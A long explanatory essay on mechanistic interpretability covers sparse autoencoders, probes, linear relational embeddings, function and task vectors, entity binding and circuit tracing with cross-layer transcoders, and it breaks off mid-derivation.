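# Recovering the Algorithms and Relations Inside Neural Networks

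## What would it take to learn an algorithm, and not just features, from a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, so nobody writes the resulting program directly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

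An algorithm here means a step-by-step procedure that a person could state and run without the network. Much of the field's work has found features instead. These are directions or single units in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an input. Each feature responds to one recognisable property, such as a curve in an image or a mention of dogs in a text. Researchers have become good at finding features and now have catalogues of millions, but these catalogues don't show how the network uses some features to compute others.

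### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks under study are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector then runs up through the layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work in two steps, which look like this once the normalisation operations are left out:

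h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it reaches the layer, and h″ is what the layer passes on. Since each step only adds to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Anyone analyzing the model can therefore ask how much each component contributed.

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between token positions. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at every position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position it can attend to, scales the results, and converts them into weights that sum to one. Then it adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. In a sentence about a cat that ends in "it", a head at "it" might put most of its weight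 on "cat" and copy information from there.

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂ at each position separately. The matrix W₁ projects the stream into a larger space, σ applies a nonlinear function (a common choice replaces every negative number with zero), and W₂ projects the result back to the stream's original size. In the rough division of labour that Barez and colleagues describe, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

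### Superposition, and how sparse autoencoders find features

Early researchers studied networks one neuron at a time, with some success. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions.

For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another. Reading one of the three then picks up some interference from the other two. If features are rarely active at the same time, this interference seldom matters, and the network can represent an extra feature. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models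 is still unproven, and they point to work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If superposition is right, the useful units are directions, and somebody has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder E converts an activation vector h into a much longer vector z = E(h), and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

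‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Ideally, each activation is reconstructed as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a given entry is largest, look for what those inputs have in common, and give the entry a name such as "legal language" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

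The dictionary loses some of the information in the network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from a dictionary of 16 million entries. Its predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Dictionaries built from general web-style text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries built from chat conversations had one.

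Sparse autoencoders have a deeper limit, which would remain even if their reconstruction were perfect. They decompose activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the network's operations, but the operations themselves are encoded in the weights. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the method's conceptual problems, because getting from the dictionary to the mechanism takes further, often laborious analysis.

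### Probes and interventions

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe tests for a quantity that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher labels a set of inputs with the quantity's value and trains a small classifier to predict that value from the activations at some point in the network. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations at that point contain information about the quantity.

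A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, because they contain something merely correlated with the quantity being probed for. Probes also find only what someone thought to look for, which seriously limits their use for discovering anything unexpected.

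Researchers test causation with interventions, in which they change an activation while the network runs and measure what happens downstream. They can set a component to zero (ablation), push the activations along a feature's direction (steering), or paste in the value the component took on a different input (patching). Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the simplest case in *Toward Transparent AI*: if a neuron in an image classifier really detects dogs, removing it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. They add that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons are disturbed with it.

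A successful intervention is much better evidence than a successful probe, but it shows only that a component matters for a behaviour. It doesn't show how the component's value enters the calculation or whether other components do the same job. For example, a direction that makes a language model refuse requests may be only one of several ways in which the model represents refusal.

### Mass, distance and the missing law

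Suppose researchers study a network that predicts the forces between pairs of bodies. They find features for the two masses and for the distance between them, and ablating any of these features ruins the predictions. Have they learned Newton's law of gravitation from the network?

Suppose a network predicts the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find features in it for the two masses and the distance between them. They have learned which quantities go into the calculation, but not how the network combines them. Newton's law combines them as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance and G is a constant. A network that divided by r instead of r² would have the same features, and so would one that stored a table of forces at the distances it saw in training and interpolated between them. Accurate predictions may not identify the rule either, because a crude rule can fit nearly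 as well when the data cover a narrow range. If r varies only between 1 and 1.1, the inverse-square rule reduces the force to about 83% of its starting value, and a straight line with the right initial slope reduces it to 80%.

A better experiment would hold the masses fixed, double the internal value for distance, and measure the force that the later layers compute. A drop to a quarter would fit an inverse-square law, while a drop to a half would fit division by distance. Repeating this over a wide range of distances would identify the relation, provided that the direction being changed is the one the later layers use.

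In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did accurately. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) to output the force vector on a planet. The forces it produced implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each slice of the data. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics, partial rules that each give the right answer on some inputs. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the model lacked Newton's law than it does about which rules the model used instead.

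A model can track planets without having a law of gravity, because it can fit a curve to the path so far and extend it without computing a force. The title of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, refers to this difference. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, which Newton later explained by forces. *From Kepler to Newton* notes that forces failed to emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 with up to 20 billion tokens of training data. Someone who looked for Newton's forces inside such a network would find, at best, a good description of the orbits' shapes.

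In an influential account from the middle of the last century, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and starting conditions. But not every such deduction is an explanation. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, and also the height from the shadow, yet only the pole explains the shadow. Mechanistic accounts instead explain a phenomenon by the organised entities and activities that produce it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, represent this idea as a pair, (V, f), where V contains the entities and their properties, and f is the activity through which they change. In the gravity example, the masses and the distance belong to V, and the inverse-square rule is f. Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for finding V.

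### Three levels of description

Knowing f does not tell us which algorithm the network uses to compute it. The neuroscientist David Marr held that we need to describe an information-processing system at three levels: the function it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the physical implementation of the algorithm. For example, one person might multiply 48 by 25 using long multiplication, while another takes a quarter of 4,800. They compute the same function with different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on paper or on a chip. In a neural network, the third level is the particular weights, neurons and heads that carry out the algorithm.

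If doubling the distance cuts a network's predicted force to a quarter, that is evidence about the function the network computes, but not about the algorithm it uses. The network might divide the product of the masses by the square of the distance. Or it might add the logs of the masses, subtract twice the log of the distance, and convert the result back at the end. Both procedures give the same output for every input, but they compute different intermediate quantities. Researchers can tell them apart by finding a quantity that only one of them needs, such as the log of the distance, then changing it and checking that the output changes as it would under that procedure.

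Other kinds of findings can also be sorted by level. Comparing inputs with outputs provides evidence about the function, but only for the inputs tested. A feature or a successful probe provides part of an algorithmic account, because it identifies a representation that a procedure could operate on but none of the procedure's steps. An ablation that shows which heads matter for a task belongs to the implementation level.

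Finding a circuit is more ambitious than finding individual features. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. Attribution graphs, which trace such connections for a single prompt, are the most developed version for language models. A wiring diagram alone describes only the implementation. To explain the algorithm, researchers must also state what each part computes and test that explanation successfully on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues report that published circuits have often matched a model's average behaviour on a task but approximated individual cases poorly. If a circuit matches the model only on average, it probably doesn't describe the procedure the model runs.

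The algorithmic level is easy to underrate when the function is familiar. Researchers who trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, knew from the start what function it computed. They expected nothing unusual, but found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms.

A network may also have no single algorithm to find. Marr thought that large computations should be split into modules that are as independent as the task allows, because that makes a system easier to debug and improve. Ordinary training doesn't require this. If a network's weights encode a hundred overlapping heuristics, its arithmetic is still trivially an algorithm, but writing it down might not teach anyone much about the task.

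### Microscope AI

Recovering a network's algorithm could make the network safer or easier to correct, or let people learn from it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described a proposal for learning from networks called "microscope AI". He cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of the ideas of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah credits the name to Nick Cammarata.

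The proposal is to train a model to predict some body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and use those insights to decide what to do. The model itself never acts in the world. Olah illustrates the idea with Google Translate, which people normally use as a tool for its output. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system has implicitly acquired.

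Learning an algorithm from a network demands much more of interpretability than checking a model for faults. Someone using a network as an ordinary tool can copy out its answer without knowing the procedure that produced it. To do the task without the network, they need a procedure they can carry out in their head, on paper, or in conventional software. A list of grammatical features, for example, would not be enough to translate a sentence. The translator would also need to know how the features relate to one another and what to do with them in what order. Olah's picture of success, as Hubinger relays it, is a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can read, perhaps as much code as the Linux kernel.

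Features on their own can still be useful. As one existing example of microscope AI, Sharkey and colleagues list a study that used an image network to find previously unknown visible traits of immune cells that predict which proteins the cells express. A biologist can investigate such a trait without knowing how the network weighed it. The trait is a new variable that the biologist still has to explain.

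There are two doubts about the larger ambition. Posner and colleagues object that interpretability is about interpreting the model, not the world. The other doubt is that a network may not have learned the law at all, as in the orbit experiment, where better tools would not have helped. Anything recovered from a network therefore needs to be checked against both the network and reality, and calling it new also requires comparing it with what people already knew.

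Olah himself raised the other doubt. He expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human performance, because stronger models form crisper concepts. Past human performance, he expected them to become harder to interpret again, because their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. Hubinger thought that AI assistance for the human inspector might reduce or even prevent this later drop in interpretability. If Olah is right, the networks most likely to contain a method unknown to humans will also have the concepts that take the most work to learn.

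## How do language models represent relations between concepts?

A relation connects a subject to an object. "Capital of", for example, connects France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Features for France and Paris don't show how a model gets from one to the other when it correctly completes "The capital of France is". The model might store a separate association for each country, or apply one operation that turns any country into its capital. Or it might infer from the prompt that the answer should be a capital, and then retrieve the capital from what it has stored about France.

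### Vector offsets

The oldest proposal is that a relation is a fixed vector. Word embeddings assign one vector to each word, and they became famous in 2013 when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues solved analogies by adding and subtracting these vectors. If you take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France and add the one for Italy, you get a vector close to the one for Rome. In symbols, o ≈ s + b, where s is the subject's vector, o is the object's vector, and b is the same for every country.

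An offset can't represent every relation. Suppose adding b to "hot" gave "cold". The opposite of "cold" is "hot", so adding b again would have to give "hot", which means 2b = 0 and b does nothing. Offsets also fit poorly when many subjects share an object. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, but adding the same vector to their representations leaves them as far apart as before.

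In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single offset could represent a relation inside a transformer. They subtracted the subject's vector from the object's vector, averaged the result over a few examples of the relation, and added that average to the vectors of new subjects. The predictions from this method matched the model's own answers much less often than those from a method that also multiplied the subject's vector by a matrix.

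### Linear relational embeddings

That method approximates each relation as o ≈ Ws + b, with its own matrix W and vector b. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed such linear relational embeddings around 2000 as a way to build relations into a network. Hernandez and colleagues looked for them in language models that weren't designed to have them.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the residual stream at the last token of the subject, partway up the model, and let o be the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the model reads off its next word. The layers in between compute some complicated function o = F(s). Close to any particular subject s₀, though, a smooth function is nearly a straight line:

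F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian of F at s₀, so each entry is the rate at which one component of o changes as one component of s changes. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b at eight example subjects and averaged them. They derived the map from the model's own computation, without training anything. The averaged matrix underestimated how much the output changes, so they multiplied it by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters).

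A linear map estimated from eight musicians could easily fail for a ninth, so the researchers measured how often the map's top word for a new subject matched the model's. They call this rate faithfulness. They tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, including the locations of landmarks, the colours of fruit, and the genders that people associate with occupations. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for a majority of subjects.

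Linear methods failed badly on other relations. None scored above 6% on the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies when prompted. The methods tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such sets of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

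A map that predicts the answers might still have nothing to do with how the model gets them. So they ran the map backwards to calculate what change in s should turn one answer into another:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the researchers used an approximate inverse that ignores the matrix's weakest directions. If o′ is the output state for a guitarist, then adding Δs to the state for Miles Davis should make GPT-J complete the sentence with "guitar". For the relations they examined closely, these edits worked about as well as substituting the guitarist's whole state. When they chose each relation's layer and matrix rank to make the edits succeed, the edits worked best for the relations with the most faithful maps (a correlation of 0.84). The correlation was much weaker when they chose these settings for faithfulness.

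The maps can also recover facts from a model when its output is false. Hernandez and colleagues tried to mislead GPT-J by stating a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then starting the same sentence a third time. The model's top answer was true only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the last mention of the subject, the map's top answer was true 54% of the time.

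### Does the model store a matrix for each relation?

W summarises the combined effect of many layers on one kind of prompt, rather than being a "capital of" matrix stored somewhere in the model's weights. Hernandez and colleagues found that it works only on a subject the early layers have already processed, and that the method did poorly on the subject's raw embedding. By the middle of the network, the state for "Miles Davis" seems to already encode that he played the trumpet, along with other facts about him.

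Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested how much of the method's success comes from this earlier processing. In OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, they found the same unevenness as before, with the map for capitals agreeing with the model 87.5% of the time and the map for people's fathers 7.5%. To build a readout without using a relation, they put entities of one type, such as countries, into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and averaged the Jacobians. They applied this readout to each subject and recorded how highly it ranked the answer the model gives when asked about a specific relation.

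Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the fitted maps. The output the model already favors for a subject, before the prompt asks a question, therefore largely predicts which relations will look linear. The map from first names to genders was more faithful than the readout predicted, presumably because there are only two possible answers. The map for universities looked faithful partly because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Both this study and the original scored only the first token of an answer, which inflates the results for relations like these.

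The correlation doesn't prove that the subject's representation causes the linearity, and Rohweder and colleagues used the same subjects to choose each map's settings and to score it. But their result fits an account of factual recall that they draw from earlier experiments. In that account, MLP layers add many attributes to the subject, based largely on its name. Information about the relation moves separately to the end of the prompt, where attention heads extract the attribute the relation specifies. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Ravfogel and others examined a one-layer network. Each subject's embedding in that network is a sum of its attributes, and a small MLP selects among them according to the relation.

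If that's right, relations share a pool of facts about each subject, and "capital of" differs from other relations mostly in which of those facts it selects. Rohweder and colleagues cite work by Valer and others, also from 2026, that points the same way. It found that the linearity of a relation varied with the model, the layer and even the phrasing of the relation. If a model stored a single matrix for "capital of", the phrasing should make little difference.

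All of these maps run only from subject to object. Hernandez and colleagues calculated the inverse used in their edits themselves, so it isn't evidence that the model can answer the reverse question. Many relations have no single reverse answer. In the data that Rohweder and colleagues used, for example, each continent has an average of 189 landmarks. Even for capitals, a faithful map from France to Paris doesn't show whether the model can recover France from Paris. When asked which country has Paris as its capital, the model starts from its state for Paris, which may or may not contain France in a usable form.

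### Function vectors

A language model can infer a relation from examples, even if the prompt doesn't name it. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it will usually answer "slow". Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, two groups independently found that the model compresses the examples into something close to a single vector that researchers can extract and use elsewhere.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with the attention heads, because attention carries information from the examples to the end of the prompt. They extracted a vector for each task as follows.

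1. They collected prompts with examples of one task, keeping those the model answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task and the model usually did worse.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts while replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
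4. They repeated this for every head, averaged the effects over all the tasks, and kept the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J they kept 10 of its 448 heads.
5. For each task, they added up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

The same 10 attention heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. They are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

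To use a function vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers. On prompts with a single word and no examples, this raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These figures count only queries that the model could answer given ten examples, so they measure how often the vector can trigger an ability the model already has.

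The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the opposite of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the antonym vector added. With the country-to-capital vector, it completed "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam".

Function vectors appear to do more than make certain words more likely. The country-to-capital vector does favour Moscow, Bangkok and Paris when it is read directly as a distribution over words. But Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 words, and the substitute for antonyms reached 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the real vector. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they work by triggering further computation that takes several layers.

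### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole residual stream at one token instead of selecting heads. They gave the model some examples followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and copied the state at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the state at its arrow, at the same layer, with the copied one. Using an irrelevant query ensures that the copied state can't contain the answer to the new query.

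Across 18 tasks, pasting in the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. Without the vector or the examples, they reached 10–20%. In another test, the prompt contained examples of one task while the pasted vector came from a different one, and the model mostly followed the vector. When the examples gave the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

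Hendel and colleagues say they can't explain how the model forms or uses the vector, and they tested only simple tasks with single-token answers. Later work has confirmed the basic effect and added some detail. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the heads behind function vectors as a different mechanism from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers another way to choose the heads, based on how far their outputs on a task differ from their usual outputs on ordinary text.

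Other results limit the claim. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors and task vectors carry similar information, but that both tend to work only at the token just before the answer. The model doesn't seem to hold a reusable description of the task throughout the prompt. The same study could not get function vectors to work without examples on Google's Gemma 3 models, so the method may not work on every newer model. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but still calls the mechanism poorly understood.

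### Composing functions by adding vectors

If tasks are vectors, perhaps one can build new tasks by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. They extracted vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and giving the capital of the first item. From these they calculated a vector for a fourth task:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

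Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the new vector should produce "Paris". They did the same with other operations in place of "capital". The results for GPT-J were mixed:

| Operation on the last word | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted for the task | Vector composed from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give its first letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% |
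| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Put it in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Give its opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The composed vector did nearly twice as well as ten worked examples on capitals, but it was close to useless on translation and opposites. Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes depend on combining two different kinds of operation, one that picks a word from the list and one that transforms it.

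Vector addition couldn't produce composition in general, because it gives the same result in any order, while the order of two functions often matters. For example, adding one to a number and then doubling it gives a different result from doubling it and then adding one. The experiment shows that the model can sometimes combine a choice of input with a choice of operation, which is much less than being able to write programs by adding vectors.

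### Binding attributes to entities in context

Some relations hold only within a text. After reading "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", a model can predict that Box Z contains the coffee, which it could not have learned in training. Features for coffee, stone and both boxes would still be active if the contents were swapped, so the model also has to represent which object is in which box.

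*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that language models link entities to their attributes with tags called binding IDs. The activations for an entity contain a representation of that entity and a tag for its pair, and the activations for its attribute contain the same tag. When a question mentions an entity, the model finds its tag and retrieves the attribute with the matching tag. The tags don't depend on what the entities and attributes are, so the same tags can be used for boxes, people or countries.

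To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the activations for two attributes. The model still paired each attribute with its original entity, as one would expect if the tag moves with the activation. If the model looked up attributes by their place in the text, the swap would have made it mix up the answers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which the pairs appeared, and reported that this subspace plays a causal role in binding. The tag may therefore be a label such as "first" or "second" that the model assigns by order of appearance and that stays with the activation when a researcher moves it.

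A tag of this kind indicates only that two things belong together. The same tag would apply whether the coffee is in the box, under it or for sale next to it, so the model must represent the relation itself somewhere else.

### One concept feeding several computations

If a model uses the same representation of a subject for many relations, changing that representation should change its answers to many questions at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) tested this in Anthropic's Claude models.

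Gurnee and colleagues use the same mathematics as linear relational embeddings without tying it to a relation. They computed the Jacobian from a middle layer to the model's final states and averaged it over a thousand varied prompts and over all later positions in each. This gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction at that layer, roughly the one that makes the model more likely to output the word at some point. They call the space of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. At any moment, a few dozen of these directions are active, and the J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations.

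They then took prompts about different properties of France, such as its capital, language and continent. In each prompt, they swapped the activation's component along the "France" direction with its component along the "China" direction and left the rest alone. The edit was the same for every prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with China's capital, language and continent. The edit contains nothing about capitals or languages, so the later layers must supply the relation.

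Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and only 76 made the expected answer the model's top choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swaps worked best with countries and worst with number words, and they failed most often when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't line up with the words for them.

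Swaps also redirected chains of two relations, like the chain needed to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without mentioning spiders. When "spider" was swapped for "ant", it answered 6. Over 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken middle step changed the answer as expected 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the animal to find the number, and that the swap didn't work simply because the "ant" direction contained some "6".

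Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. They claim that the J-space functions similarly, without all of the architecture the theory describes, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Much of what a model does with a concept doesn't go through this shared route. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, and asked it for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a model can have the same information in more than one form and use different forms for different tasks.

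It is unclear whether Claude needs the J-space to recall simple facts. Anthropic's summary of the research lists this among the things Claude can do without the J-space, yet swapping one direction in the J-space changed the model's answer about the capital of France. Both can be true if the J-space is one of several routes to the answer, so that overwriting it changes the answer but removing it has little effect. The tests in which Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space don't settle the question. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, but scores on trivia questions that require the model to produce the answer itself fell below those of Haiku 4.5.

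### What a recovered relation tells us

The maps describe the model, and they revealed no new facts about the world because researchers chose all of these relations in advance and already knew the answers. Hernandez and colleagues scored a map by whether it matched the model's answer, so if a model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful map would give the same answer. Their data include the association between doctors and men, which a map can reproduce even though any particular doctor may not be a man.

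Even a perfect map would not be an algorithm that people could use. The matrix for capitals takes as input a state that the model produces after it has done most of the computation needed to find the capital, so nobody could use the matrix without the network. The matrix also doesn't explain why Paris is the capital of France. The reason is historical, and a model can learn the pairing from text without learning that history.

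Some relations follow a rule, such as the relation from a word to its capitalised form or from a letter to the next one in the alphabet. For these, the model could contain a procedure worth recovering. A function vector for capitalisation makes GPT-J apply such a procedure, but the procedure itself is in later layers, so finding it requires tracing the computation through them.

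## How does circuit tracing turn one answer into a graph of steps?

Circuit tracing is a method for following a language model's computation from the prompt to the answer. For each prompt, it produces an attribution graph in which most nodes are active features and the edges give the linear effect of one node on another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the version that later work builds on and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

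The main obstacle is the MLP. Because of its nonlinear step, the effect of one input on the output depends on all the other inputs. If researchers train one sparse autoencoder on the activations before an MLP and another on the activations after it, no fixed weight connects a feature in the first to a feature in the second. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is built like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder.

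### Training a cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder covers a single layer. Transformers often amplify the same information over several layers, so training a separate transcoder for each layer produces a chain of near-identical features. In a graph for one analogy prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. To represent the whole chain with a single feature, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

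Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l and yₗ the output of the model's MLP there. The encoder Eₗ computes the feature activations aₗ, and the decoders D combine the features from layer l and every earlier layer into a reconstruction ŷₗ:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The number before this step is the feature's preactivation. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

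Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error summed over the layers, and the second is a sparsity penalty summed over all features in all layers. Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is all its decoder vectors joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active feature adds about as much to the penalty as a very strongly active one. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

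The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active at a time, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

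### Building the replacement model

Swapping all the MLPs for transcoder features gives a replacement model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it from start to finish, errors in early layers fed into later ones. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

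A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model that gives exactly the original's output. They run the original on the prompt and record three things:

1. the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position
2. the denominators that the normalisation steps divide by
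3. the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it

They then hold the attention patterns and denominators fixed and add back the recorded differences as constants, which become the graph's error nodes. An error node sends input to later nodes but receives none, so tracing stops there.

The two models can agree exactly on one prompt and still work differently, because the constants would make up for any discrepancy. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

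### Computing the edges

With attention and normalisation fixed, nothing between one feature and the next is nonlinear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is a virtual weight. To get w, one takes the vectors that the source writes, carries them along every linear path to the target, and measures how well the result lines up with the target's encoder vector. The paths run through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Nobody has to list them one by one, because the software gets all the edges into a target from a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes this implementation.

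The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation. Here is an invented example. Suppose a "Paris" feature receives input from a "France" feature with activation 2 and a "capital" feature with activation 1. Both virtual weights are 1.5, and an error node contributes −0.5. Then

preactivation of "Paris" = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 4

If the "Paris" feature's threshold is 2, its value of 4 makes it active. We can also use the graph to predict the effect of removing each input. Removing "France" leaves 1, which is below the threshold, so "Paris" becomes inactive. Removing "capital" leaves 2.5, so "Paris" stays active but is weaker.

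A graph has nodes for the prompt tokens and the most likely output tokens, as well as for features and errors. Tracing usually starts at an output node and works backwards, but it can start from any linear readout. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the graph the same way but starts from a probe's score, so the graph traces why the model's activations align with a concept instead of why the model produced a word.

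### Pruning the graph and grouping its nodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. In the example, the edges of 3, 1.5 and −0.5 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "Paris" supplies half the input to the output token, then "France" has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on the output by that route. Adding up the routes of every length gives

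B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

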